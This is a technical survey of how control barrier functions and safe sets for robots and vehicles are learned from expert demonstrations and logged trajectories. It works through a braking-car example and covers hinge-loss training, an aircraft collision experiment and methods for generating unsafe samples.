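# Learning control barrier functions and safe sets from demonstrations and logged trajectories

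## Control barrier functions, safe sets and the data they are learned from

A control barrier function is used to keep a machine out of states it must never enter. It assigns a number h(x) to every state x, which comprises the quantities that determine the machine's future motion, such as positions, speeds and angles. From any state where h(x) is non-negative, the machine can apply controls that keep h(x) non-negative from then on. Engineers have used these functions ("barriers" for short) in adaptive cruise control, walking robots, quadrotors and multi-robot teams, and mostly wrote them by hand. A newer line of work fits barriers to demonstrations by human experts or to logs of a robot's past behavior.

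Almost all of this work assumes control-affine dynamics,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the control, chosen from a set U of allowed values. The term f(x) gives the motion when u is zero, and g(x) gives the effect of the control. Both may be nonlinear in x, but u enters linearly. Authors also assume that f and g are locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, a finite constant bounds how much they change per unit of distance. If the controller is also Lipschitz, each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory.

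The failure set contains the states that are themselves violations, such as collisions. A state outside it can still be unsafe, because a machine moving at speed may be unable to avoid entering it. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. It is control-invariant if, from every state in the set, some allowed control can keep the system inside forever. If a control-invariant set does not overlap the failure set, the system can avoid failure from any state in it. A barrier h is a way of describing such a set, and the states where h(x) ≥ 0 form its certified set. They are called this even if h is badly fitted, in which case the machine may be unable to stay in the set.

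### The derivative condition and the safety filter

What makes h a barrier is a condition on how fast it can fall. At every state of the region in question, some allowed control must satisfy

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is ḣ, the rate at which h changes as the system moves under u. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. The inequality means that h can decrease quickly deep inside the certified set but only slowly near the boundary, and that it cannot decrease on the boundary.

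The derivative condition keeps the system inside the safe set because of a 1942 result by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) give in English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. A solution of a differential equation can stay in a closed set exactly when, from every point of the set, a short step in very nearly the direction of motion lands on another point of the set. If the set has the form h(x) ≥ 0 and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, this reduces to ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary, which the derivative condition guarantees because α(0) = 0. When α(h) = γh, a more direct argument is that ḣ ≥ −γh implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h stays positive if it starts positive.

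Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) show in *Control Barrier Functions* that a system pushed out of the certified set by noise or modeling error moves back toward it, because h is negative outside the set and the condition forces h to rise. They also show that the condition is not very restrictive. If the certified set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, and some controller can keep the system inside, then h satisfies the derivative condition on that set for some α.

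A barrier becomes a controller through the safety filter. Some nominal controller (a human driver, a planner, a learned policy) proposes a command u_nom, and at each time step the filter solves

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The constraint is linear in u because the dynamics are. If the limits on u are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve very fast. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) cites related controllers that ran at 200 to 1,000 updates a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. The filter leaves a command unchanged if it meets the constraint and otherwise replaces it with the nearest one that does. If h is a true barrier, such a command exists at every state in the certified set.

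### A car braking before a wall

A car d meters from a wall drives toward it at speed v. The control u is the car's acceleration, and the brakes can decelerate it by at most 5 m/s², so u ≥ −5. The dynamics are ḋ = −v and v̇ = u, and the failure set is d < 0.

The obvious candidate is the geometric rule h = d, and it is not good enough. At d = 1 and v = 10 the rule holds, yet the car needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 meters to stop. There is a second defect. The derivative of d is −v, which does not contain u, so a filter built on this rule has nothing it can adjust. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, make both points about the same system in general form. The well-known remedy is to subtract the minimum stopping distance. Here that distance is v²/10, which gives, for v ≥ 0,

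h = d − v²/10.

The derivative of h is ḣ = −v − (v/5)u. Under full braking, u = −5, this becomes −v + v = 0, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. Since −α(h) ≤ 0 whenever h ≥ 0, full braking meets the derivative condition everywhere in the certified set, so the set is control-invariant. It is also the largest such set, because from any state with h < 0 the car hits the wall even under full braking.

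Suppose the driver requests a gentle acceleration of +1 m/s² at v = 10, with α(h) = γh and γ = 1 per second. The constraint is then −10 − 2u ≥ −h.

| Distance d | h | Constraint on u | Filtered command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | u ≤ 5 | +1 (unchanged) |
| 15 m | 5 | u ≤ −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | u ≤ −5 | −5 (full braking) |
| 8 m | −2 | u ≤ −6 | none exists |

In the last row, the quadratic program has no solution, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full brakes. The constant γ sets how early the filter intervenes. A car coasting at 10 m/s starts braking 20 meters from the wall with γ = 1 and 12 meters from it with γ = 5.

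The same idea works for some other systems. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues subtract the analogous term, lateral speed squared over twice the maximum lateral acceleration, from the distance to the lane limit. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) applies the stopping-distance idea repeatedly, for systems in which the control acts on a third or higher derivative of position. Most machines, though, have no simple formula for stopping distance.

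### From barrier certificates to learned barriers

The word "barrier" came to this field from verification. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. A barrier certificate applies the same idea to a system whose controller is already fixed, and proves that the system never reaches the failure set. In the sign convention used here, the certificate had to satisfy ḣ ≥ 0. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer gave the first definition of a control barrier function, which required in effect that some control u achieve ḣ ≥ 0.

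That requirement is much too strict to impose on the whole certified set. For the car it becomes −v − (v/5)u ≥ 0, or u ≤ −5 at any positive speed, so the car would have to brake as hard as it can even a kilometer from the wall. Aaron Ames and colleagues relaxed the requirement. Their first version, from 2014, used functions that grow without bound at the edge of the safe set. The later version, which nearly everyone now learns, requires ḣ ≥ −α(h), keeps h finite and also defines it outside the set.

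An engineer still has to find h, and the cruise-control example in the 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues shows how quickly that work grows. The state consists of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. They began with a headway rule, which requires the gap in meters to be at least 1.8 times the car's speed in meters per second. In simulation, the resulting filter exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration because the rule did not account for them. They then derived two barriers that respect bounded forces, a simple one that is overcautious and a more complicated one that certifies the largest possible set if rolling resistance is ignored.

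One automatic method computes the largest control-invariant set by solving a partial differential equation (the Hamilton–Jacobi equation) on a grid over the state space. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the state dimension, and Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at about four dimensions. Sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial barrier by convex optimization, needs polynomial dynamics and also scales badly. Chen and colleagues favor a third method, which fixes a backup maneuver, such as full braking, and certifies the states from which that maneuver ends safely. This avoids the grid, but the computer must simulate the maneuver at every time step, and the quality of the certified set depends on the maneuver chosen.

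Neural networks are useful here because they can represent complicated functions of many variables. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe the standard method: sample many states, penalize the network wherever the barrier conditions fail, and train until the penalty is small. They also warn that even a penalty of zero is only statistical evidence, because training checks finitely many points. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, emphasize a further problem: covering the whole state space with samples brings back the exponential growth that ruled out the grid. Demonstrations and logs offer a way around this because they concentrate on states that the machine actually visits, and collecting them requires no new crashes.

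### Four kinds of data

Recorded data can give a learner examples of safe and unsafe states, but learning to separate them is not enough to learn a barrier. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, about an earlier method that trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell safe regions from unsafe ones. Nothing in its training ensured that any control could keep the system in the region it labeled safe. For the car, a perfect classifier trained only on collisions would return the rule d ≥ 0. A learner must also identify states where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be avoided, and for that it needs to know what the controls do. The kinds of data in use differ mainly in how much of this information they provide.

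**Safe-only expert demonstrations.** Robey and colleagues learn from pairs of states and controls recorded from an expert who never violated the safety specification, and they assume that f and g are known. In one of their tests, the experts were people steering two drones past each other in a video game. Such data don't show where the safe set ends. Suppose a cautious driver never brakes harder than 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, this driver is never closer to the wall than 10²/6, or about 16.7 meters, while the true limit is 10 meters. From the recording alone, we cannot tell whether the states in between are safe. Robey and colleagues leave such states uncertified because their certified set must lie within a small distance of the demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also uses a controller that pursues the same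 task and may be unsafe. The method infers a constraint and uses it to label newly simulated states, so it still needs the dynamics.

**Logs with labeled failures.** Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, assume trajectories whose states are labeled safe or unsafe, and where the dynamics are unknown they fit f and g to the same log. What the labels mean depends on who assigned them. In their two-dimensional navigation task, states within the obstacle's radius count as unsafe, states beyond the radius plus a buffer of 3 units count as safe, and training skips the band between. This works well for their agent because it sets its own velocity directly and can stop at once. Chen and colleagues point out that assuming direct control of velocity is close to assuming unlimited force. For the braking car, a log labeled by contact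 alone would mark d = 5, v = 10 as safe, half a second before an unavoidable crash. A fixed log may also lack the states that the machine reaches once the filter changes its commands (a problem known as distribution shift).

**Partly labeled logs.** Yu and colleagues are more careful about those last moments. They label the collision state unsafe and leave the nine steps before it, 1.8 seconds in their simulations, unlabeled. For a car driving steadily into the wall at 10 m/s, that window starts 18 meters from the wall. The driver could still have stopped in time during the first 8 meters, but not during the last 10. Either label would be wrong for part of the window, so leaving it unlabeled seems right. To fill in the missing labels, Yu and colleagues use a dynamics function that predicts where a control leads. They also want to use data from several mediocre controllers, whereas earlier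 methods relied on successful runs or on one good controller. This makes the labels harder to guess, since the same state can precede a crash in one run and a safe stop in another.

**Offline datasets without a dynamics model.** An offline dataset is a fixed log of transitions, each consisting of a state, a control and the next state, with no chance to collect more. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) assumes such a log and a known function that is negative exactly on the failure set. The log doesn't show what would have happened under controls that nobody tried. If every driver in the log brakes at 3 m/s² at most, the data support the barrier d − v²/6, which is safe but overly cautious, and contain no evidence that d − v²/10 would also be safe. *V-OCBF* aims to improve on the average behavior in the log by favoring the best actions it contains, but deliberately stays within those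 actions. It trains the barrier without a dynamics model, but its safety filter still contains f and g, so the machine needs a model of them at run time.

All four kinds of data include the controls, but *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier from observed states, without controls or safety labels. It uses adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behavior from the expert's. The barrier is therefore learned while the policy is still acting in the environment, which is not possible with a fixed log.

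## Turning the barrier conditions into a training problem

Robey and colleagues' training problem is nearly the same as the support vector machine they criticized, with one constraint added. That support vector machine comes from *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* (Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues, 2020), in which a robot learns the outlines of unknown obstacles from its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Each point where a beam hits an obstacle becomes an unsafe sample, and moving that point back along the beam by a fixed distance gives a safe sample. The classifier is the function with the smallest weights that is at least 1 on the safe samples and at most −1 on the unsafe ones. Since the samples may not separate cleanly, the method allows errors but penalizes them. The penalty is infinite for calling an unsafe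 sample safe and finite for the reverse, so any errors make the robot more cautious.

Srinivasan and colleagues use the resulting function directly as h in the safety filter. They prove that the robot stays in the learned region, but the proof assumes that the learned function is a valid barrier. This assumption caused no problems in their simulations, where the robot's dynamics were ẋ = u with no limit on u. Such a robot has a control that meets the derivative condition wherever the gradient of h is nonzero. Its paths closely matched those of a robot that knew the true obstacle shapes, with an average correlation of 0.988 over ten cases.

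The braking car, for which a classifier returns roughly h = d, does not have this freedom. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) report in *VertexCBF* that early learned barriers, including this one, often perform poorly when the control acts on acceleration rather than velocity or when the actuators are weak, as is true of most vehicles.

### The constrained problem

Robey and colleagues choose h by solving

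minimize ‖h‖, subject to

- h(xᵢ) ≥ m_safe at each safe sample,
- h(xᵢ) ≤ −m_unsafe at each negative sample,
- ∇h(xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)uᵢ) + α(h(xᵢ)) ≥ m_dyn at each demonstrated pair (xᵢ, uᵢ).

The three constants m are positive margins. The safe samples are states the expert visited, and the negative samples are points generated in a layer around the demonstrated region. Only the third constraint involves the dynamics or the controls.

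Removing a constraint shows what it does. Without the negative samples, a constant function solves the problem, because its gradient is zero and the other two constraints hold once the constant is large enough. That function certifies every state as safe, including collisions. Without the safe samples, the certified set may be empty. Derajić and colleagues describe a similar failure when training a network to satisfy an equation that the ideal barrier obeys, starting from a known function that is negative on the failure set. Any constant no greater than that function's minimum also satisfies the equation, but it certifies no states. They therefore add target values, computed in advance at scattered states, to pull the network away from such solutions.

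Without the derivative constraint, the training problem is to find the smallest-norm function that separates two groups of samples by fixed margins, which is nearly a support vector machine.

Minimizing the norm favors functions that achieve the margins without being steep. This matters because margins mean little unless compared with the steepness of h. If α is linear and some h satisfies all three constraints, then 10h satisfies them with margins ten times as large, yet it has the same certified set and produces the same safety filter. The full problem also explicitly caps how fast h and the left side of the derivative constraint can change near the samples. The proof that h is valid between samples relies on these caps. They are hard to enforce during the optimization, so Robey and colleagues suggest leaving them out, measuring the slopes of the solution afterwards, and adjusting the margins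 if the slopes are too large.

The first two constraints can conflict. The outermost demonstrated states lie right next to negative samples, so h would have to be very steep to be well above zero at one and well below zero at the other. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the safe constraint for demonstrated states that are too close to a negative sample, while keeping the derivative constraint there. This lets h fall more gradually but makes the guaranteed region smaller.

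### What the derivative constraint accepts and rejects

Suppose the only demonstration for the braking car comes from a driver who brakes at a steady 3 m/s² and stops 10 centimeters short of the wall. When the car has slowed to 3 m/s, it is 1.6 meters from the wall. With α(h) = h, and ignoring the margin for now, a candidate passes at this state if ḣ ≥ −h.

| Candidate h | Value of h | Required ḣ | ḣ under the recorded control, −3 | ḣ under full braking, −5 |
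|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.6 | at least −1.6 | −3 (fails) | −3 (fails) |
| d − v²/10 | 0.7 | at least −0.7 | −1.2 (fails) | 0 (passes) |
| d − v²/6 | 0.1 | at least −0.1 | 0 (passes) | 2 (passes) |

The classifier's rule, h = d, fails under any control, as it should. But the training problem also rejects the true barrier, d − v²/10 (second row), because this driver never braked as hard as the car can. It accepts only the overly cautious d − v²/6.

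Whether a candidate passes also depends on the rate function. With α(h) = 4h, all three candidates pass at every moment of the run. One of them is h = d, which certifies as safe a car moving at 10 m/s one meter from the wall. The derivative constraint can rule out a bad candidate only at states in the data, and a steeper rate function makes the constraint easier to satisfy there. Other constraints then have to reject h = d. The negative samples can do this if they surround the demonstrated region instead of only marking collisions. For example, a state with v = 10 and d = 15 lies outside what this driver demonstrated, and a negative sample there rules out h = d.

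### The expert's control in place of the best one

A barrier needs only one allowed control at each state that keeps h from falling too fast. Robey and colleagues prove that such a control exists by showing that the expert's control meets this condition. When the expert's control fails the condition, as in the second row of the table, another allowed control may still meet it. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* that relying on the expert's control may make the result conservative.

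The training problem is stricter than "the expert's control must work", because it has a separate constraint for every recorded pair of state and control. If one driver brakes at 5 m/s² and another at 3 m/s² from the same state, h must satisfy the condition under both controls, although either would be enough to meet the definition. Adding a gentler demonstration at a state the data already cover can therefore only shrink the set of acceptable barriers. A designer with plenty of data might do better to keep only the most protective control in each neighborhood, since the validity proof requires just one recorded pair near each state.

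The restriction affects only which h training produces. At run time, the safety filter can apply any allowed control. A car using h = d − v²/6 can still brake at 5 m/s², but the filter makes it start slowing down earlier than necessary.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the experts should show how to move away from the unsafe set, which they note is easier for machines with strong actuators. The quantity ∇h·(f + gu) is largest when the system moves straight up the gradient of h, toward safer states. Demonstrations of this kind satisfy the derivative constraint with a margin even if h is fairly flat, and flatter functions remain valid farther from the samples.

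Runs that begin close to the safety limit and retreat from it would therefore be more useful than recordings of ordinary careful driving. A driver who always brakes early and gently never gets near the limit, and so never shows how to recover. Robey and colleagues designed some of the runs in their small two-dimensional example this way, starting near the edges of the demonstrated region and heading inward.

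### When the problem is convex

Fixing the control has a large computational benefit, which is probably the best argument for it. Suppose that h is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance,

h(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ_ℓφ_ℓ(x),

and that α is linear. The features can be any smooth functions of the state, and training adjusts only the weights θ. Both h(xᵢ) and ∇h(xᵢ) are then linear in θ. With uᵢ fixed, so is the left side of the derivative constraint, and each sample contributes one linear inequality. If we leave out the caps on steepness, the problem is convex. A standard solver either finds the best weights or establishes that no weights satisfy the constraints.

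For the car, the features are d and v², so h = θ₁d − θ₂v². At the state in the table, the safe constraint becomes 1.6θ₁ − 9θ₂ ≥ m_safe, and the derivative constraint with the recorded control becomes −1.4θ₁ + 9θ₂ ≥ m_dyn. The first constraint limits how much the barrier can penalize speed, and the second sets a minimum penalty.

If the solver also chooses u, the rate of change of h at that state is −3θ₁ − 6θ₂u. This contains the product of two unknowns, θ₂ and u, so the problem is no longer convex. This hardly matters for the car, because full braking is obviously best. In general, though, the best control depends on the direction of the gradient of h, which is unknown until h has been found. Dawson and colleagues describe the same difficulty in sum-of-squares programming, where the search is convex for a certificate alone or a controller alone, but not for both together.

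The other drawback of convexity is that someone has to choose the features. If no combination of them is a barrier, the solver will fail. Robey and colleagues use random Fourier features, which are cosines with randomly drawn frequencies and offsets. With enough of them, weighted sums can approximate a very rich class of functions, and 200 were enough for the two-dimensional example. Dawson and colleagues are more skeptical of fixed features in high dimensions. The number of polynomial terms, for instance, grows quickly with the number of variables. A general polynomial of degree eight in six variables has 3,003 coefficients. A neural network learns its own features, but h is then no longer linear in the weights, so the problem is no longer convex, whichever control goes into the derivative constraint.

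### The hinge loss for neural networks

Neural networks are normally trained by gradient descent on a single quantity, with no hard constraints. Robey and colleagues therefore turn each constraint into a penalty. Write [r]₊ for the larger of r and 0. The training problem becomes

minimize ‖θ‖²
 + λ_s Σ [m_safe − h(xᵢ)]₊
 + λ_u Σ [h(xᵢ) + m_unsafe]₊
 + λ_d Σ [m_dyn − ∇h(xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)uᵢ) − α(h(xᵢ))]₊,

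where the sums run over the safe samples, the negative samples and the demonstrated pairs, and θ now stands for all the weights of the network. Each bracket is zero when the sample satisfies its constraint with the full margin, and otherwise equals the shortfall. This is the hinge loss familiar from support vector machines. Samples that already satisfy their constraints exert no pull on h, so the training effort goes to the ones that don't.

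The positive constants λ set the relative weights of the three kinds of violation. The hinge version is weaker than the original constrained problem, whose solutions satisfy every constraint at every sample. A minimum of the loss may leave some violations in place if removing them would increase other terms by more, and gradient descent may not even reach the minimum. A negative sample with h = 0.1 adds only a little to the loss, but the barrier then certifies a state it was supposed to exclude. So the individual terms need checking after training, not just the total.

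Lindemann and colleagues build this check into their algorithm. After training, they test the constraints at the samples and the conditions that extend them to nearby states. If the results are unsatisfactory, they change the margins and other settings and start again. They acknowledge that "satisfactorily" in their stopping rule is loose, and that satisfying every constraint may be impossible in practice. In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) keep the same three penalties and the demonstrated control but choose the margins more systematically. They first train with all margins at zero, measure the violations on held-out states, and use a high quantile of those violations as the margins for the next round.

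The derivative penalty also restricts the architecture, because it contains the gradient of h with respect to the state, and training has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. A network of rectified linear units, the most common kind, is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps between constant values. Dawson and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions such as tanh for continuous-time barriers, and Robey and colleagues assume that h is twice continuously differentiable.

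When h is a neural network, the training problem is no longer convex, so there is much less reason to insist on the expert's control, which was used to preserve convexity. If the control limits have a simple shape, the best control is easy to compute. The rate of change of h is linear in u, so when the allowed controls form a polytope (a region with flat sides and corners, such as a box), some corner is always optimal. In their loss, Derajić and colleagues therefore evaluate the rate of change at every corner for each state and keep the largest value. There are two corners for the car (full braking and full acceleration) and sixteen for a machine with four independently limited controls. Lindemann and colleagues give a similar formula for controls limited to a ball. When f and g are known exactly and U is the unit ball, the best control contributes the norm of ∇h(x)·g(x) to the rate of change,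 and the constraint no longer includes the expert's control.

In the table, this means replacing the fourth column with the fifth, which makes d − v²/10 acceptable. Lindemann and colleagues argue that demonstrations would still be valuable because they indicate that a safe action exists at the states they visit, so the learner can expect a barrier to exist there. That seems right, but it supports using the expert's states rather than the expert's controls.

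*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the same three hinge terms without the norm, but instead takes its controls from simulated runs of the task-directed controller. It keeps every pair for which both the state and its successor are labeled safe. This supplies as many pairs as the simulator can produce, but the controller chose many of the controls with no regard for safety. The difficulty with gentle demonstrations is therefore more severe here, because near the boundary a control can move the system toward danger and still reach a state labeled safe, and h must then satisfy the derivative condition under that control too.

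### Two aircraft on a collision course

Robey and colleagues' main experiment simulates two aircraft flying in two dimensions. The state has six dimensions, two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. The four controls are each aircraft's speed, between 0.1 and 1.0, and turning rate, between −1 and 1, so neither aircraft can stop. The failure set contains all states in which the aircraft are less than 0.5 apart.

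The first dataset came from a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step. Robey and colleagues combined this controller with a barrier that other researchers had derived by hand for this problem, and ran it from 400 random starting states until the aircraft were well clear of each other. The second dataset came from people steering both aircraft in a browser simulator without a controller's help. The first dataset is in a sense the easier test, because a valid barrier had already shaped the demonstrations, while the second is closer to the situation where someone would want to learn a barrier.

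For the first dataset, the negative samples covered separations up to 0.55, and additional safe samples covered 1.5 to 2.5. Between 0.55 and 1.5, the barrier depends on the demonstrations and on how the network interpolates. In some states in that band, the aircraft can no longer stay far enough apart, whatever they do. For example, two aircraft 0.6 apart and flying straight at each other will come within about 0.43 even if both slow to the minimum speed and turn right as hard as they can. The negative samples don't include this state, and only the derivative term in the loss contains information about turning circles and minimum speeds.

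The network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. Robey and colleagues trained it for 100,000 epochs and chose the remaining settings by grid search:

| Term | Margin | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe samples | 3.0 | 2 |
| Negative samples | 0.5 | 2 |
| Derivative condition | 0.05 | 15 |

The margins in the first two rows require h to rise by at least 3.5 as the separation grows from 0.55 to 1.5. The derivative condition has by far the largest weight but a very small margin, so the search found a barrier that narrowly meets the condition at the demonstrated pairs.

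Robey and colleagues tested the learned barriers by placing the aircraft at opposite points of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, where the nominal controller alone would have made them collide. With the barrier learned from either dataset, the aircraft avoided collision from every starting position tried. With the hand-derived barrier, they also avoided collision but passed closer together. The barrier learned from the first dataset was thus more conservative than the hand-derived barrier that had helped produce its demonstrations. Using the expert's control in the derivative term would be expected to have this effect, although the large safe and negative margins could also explain it.

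The experiment shows that the hinge loss can produce a useful collision-avoidance filter from human play alone. It does not validate the forward invariance of the collision-free set, as Robey and colleagues say it does. That set cannot be invariant, because two aircraft exactly 0.5 apart and heading straight at each other will violate the limit immediately at any allowed speed. At best the smaller certified set is invariant, but the experiment is limited evidence for this because symmetric head-on encounters cover very little of a six-dimensional state space. Robey and colleagues checked the conditions under which a learned barrier is provably valid only in their two-dimensional example, where h was a sum of Fourier features, but not for either of the aircraft networks.

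## Making unsafe examples when every demonstration is safe

In the aircraft experiment, the negative samples came from a formula, because a minimum separation defined the failure set. For many tasks, nobody has such a formula. Good drivers avoid tailgating, for example, but it is hard to say exactly which states count as tailgating. Recordings of good driving don't contain failures either, so the negative samples have to come from somewhere else.

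Three methods make unsafe examples from the safe data. They all assume that a state is unsafe if no expert went near it or would have been likely to go there. This assumption is often false, which causes much of the trouble with these methods.

### A layer around the demonstrated region

Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius ε around each demonstrated state and call the union of these balls D. No ball may overlap the failure set, so if an expert passed close to an obstacle, the designer has to shrink ε or drop the closest states. They then draw negative samples, at random or on a grid, from the layer of states outside D but within σ of its boundary.

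The layer forces h to cross zero inside D, which is necessary because the expert's controls support the derivative condition only there. A thin layer is enough, since a machine that moves continuously can't leave D without passing through the layer. Training doesn't constrain h beyond the layer, so a network may assign positive values to unchecked states, including collisions. Robey and colleagues therefore define the certified set only within D and the layer.

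Making the layer requires a way to measure distance between states but no dynamics model. The choice of measure matters because a state combines quantities with different units. If we measure speed in kilometers per hour instead of meters per second, a given difference in speed counts 3.6 times as much, and different states fall in the layer.

Distance from the demonstrations also doesn't show which direction is dangerous. The driver from the previous section brakes at a steady 3 m/s² and is 1.6 meters from the wall at 3 m/s. A layer of negative examples around this run can include the states one meter closer to the wall and one meter farther away at the same speed. The closer state is correctly labeled unsafe, because the car needs at least 0.9 meters to stop and has only 0.6. The farther state is safer than the driver's, but training pushes h below zero there too. A filter built on this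 barrier may then resist braking harder than the driver did, because harder braking takes the car out of the demonstrated region on the safer side.

Robey and colleagues allow an exception that removes some of these errors. A region outside the certified set needs no negative samples if it contains no failures and every continuous path from it to a failure passes through the certified set. Once the machine reaches the certified set, the filter can keep it there. This is why widely separated aircraft could count as safe in the aircraft experiment. For the braking car, states far from the wall qualify if the certified set covers every speed from standstill to top speed. But if the driver never exceeded 10 m/s, a path can go around the certified set at 15 m/s, and the exception doesn't apply.

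Someone also has to know that the region contains no failures, because safe demonstrations alone may not show this. For example, recordings of cars circling a plaza look the same whether the middle is empty or has a fountain in it.

In Robey and colleagues' two-dimensional example, every negative sample was a safe state. The only safety requirement was that neither coordinate exceed 1. The demonstrations circled the origin at radii of about 0.27 to 0.33, with some short runs starting closer in or farther out, and the negative samples lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. With zero control, both coordinates decay to zero, so the system would stay safe forever from any of these samples. The certified set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, with roughly half the area of D. The exception would have justified dropping the inner circle of negative samples, but not the outer one.

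The number of samples needed is the main obstacle in higher dimensions. With 30 samples per side, lining the edge of a square takes about 120 samples, but covering the faces of a six-dimensional cube takes about 290 million. Robey and colleagues hope that demonstrations keep the region small, but they did not sample such a layer in the aircraft experiment.

### Relabeling the edge of the data

Lindemann and colleagues think the layer generally can't be sampled efficiently unless it has a simple shape or there is a fast test for whether a state belongs to it. They instead get unsafe examples from the demonstrations, by finding the states at the edge of the data and relabeling them as unsafe.

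To find the edge, they list the k nearest neighbors of every state and count how many lists each state appears on. States that appear on at most η lists become negative samples. The average count is always k, but states at the edge tend to have lower counts because they have neighbors on only one side. For example, with ten evenly spaced points on a line and k = 2, the two end points appear on one list each and the others on two or three, so η = 1 selects only the end points.

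The relabeled states must surround the remaining ones without gaps, or the certified set can extend past them into regions with no data. Lindemann and colleagues suggest adding artificial samples near the relabeled states to help prevent this.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a four-dimensional state and k = 200. They set η so that 40% of the expert's states became negative samples. Even a thin border can hold that many states, because much of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. The outer 6% on each side makes up 23% of a square, 40% of a four-dimensional cube and 72% of a ten-dimensional one. Relabeling a border of fixed relative width therefore relabels a larger share of the safe data as the dimension grows. The barrier still worked fairly well in CARLA. With exact state measurements, they report one collision, on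 a course not used for training.

The algorithm computes the distance between every pair of states. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues object in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) that this does not scale to large datasets. One of their datasets has 500,000 states, so the table of distances would have 250 billion entries. Faster neighbor searches don't need the full table, but they still need a sensible way to measure distance.

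Low counts can also occur in the middle of the data. A lone state halfway between two dense clusters has its nearest neighbors in both, but it is not among the nearest neighbors of any state in either cluster, so the algorithm treats it as if it were on the edge of the data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* reports that, for an inverted pendulum, the algorithm wrongly marked interior states near the controller's target as unsafe.

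The same paper measures how the resulting filters perform. When a robot had to cross a square with a round obstacle in the middle, the filter prevented all collisions, but only 9.8% of runs reached the goal. With a barrier trained on correct labels, 86.2% did. Wrongly labeling safe states as unsafe can also cause collisions. For a car that moves at a fixed speed, 69% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.3% with correct labels. One possible reason is that the filter steers away from states that only appear unsafe, and because the car can't stop, this may steer it into the real obstacle.

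### Unlikely controls, simulated for one step

Castañeda and colleagues start from controls the expert would probably not have chosen. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a behavior-cloning model, which predicts the expert's control from the state. The model gives a probability density π(u|x) over controls.
2. At a demonstrated state x, draw controls at random and keep those with π(u|x) < p, where p is a threshold.
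3. Simulate each of these controls for one time step from x. The resulting state is a negative sample.

They then train a network with the hinge loss from the previous section, but with averages instead of sums and no penalty on the size of the weights. The derivative term covers every recorded pair of state and control. Castañeda and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the filter then permits as many of the demonstrated controls as possible. As with the braking car, though, gentle demonstrations can rule out the best barrier.

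The approach comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a density model by having it distinguish real data from artificial noise. This works better when the noise is close to the data, so the simulation lasts only one step.

The method doesn't need a distance measure between states, but it needs a density model for the controls and a dynamics model, which can be learned from the same data. It also doesn't have to fill a high-dimensional layer with samples, since every negative sample is a state that the dynamics model predicts the machine could reach in one step. However, the negative samples don't enclose the data. For example, the control can noticeably change the braking car's speed in one short step, but it hardly affects the car's position. Castañeda and colleagues don't claim that the method guarantees invariance, and they require that no demonstration contain a state from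 which failure is unavoidable, even if the recording ends before the crash.

The threshold p is hard to choose because it applies to a probability density, whose scale depends on the number of controls and their units. Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each control, and p = 0.1. With one control, about 10% of the expert's choices fall below the threshold. With two controls, 63% do. With three, all of them do, because the peak density is only 0.06. Tabbara and Sibai found that the method was sensitive to p. With large values such as 0.1, they often had to retune the margins and weights to keep the barrier from taking the same value at every state.

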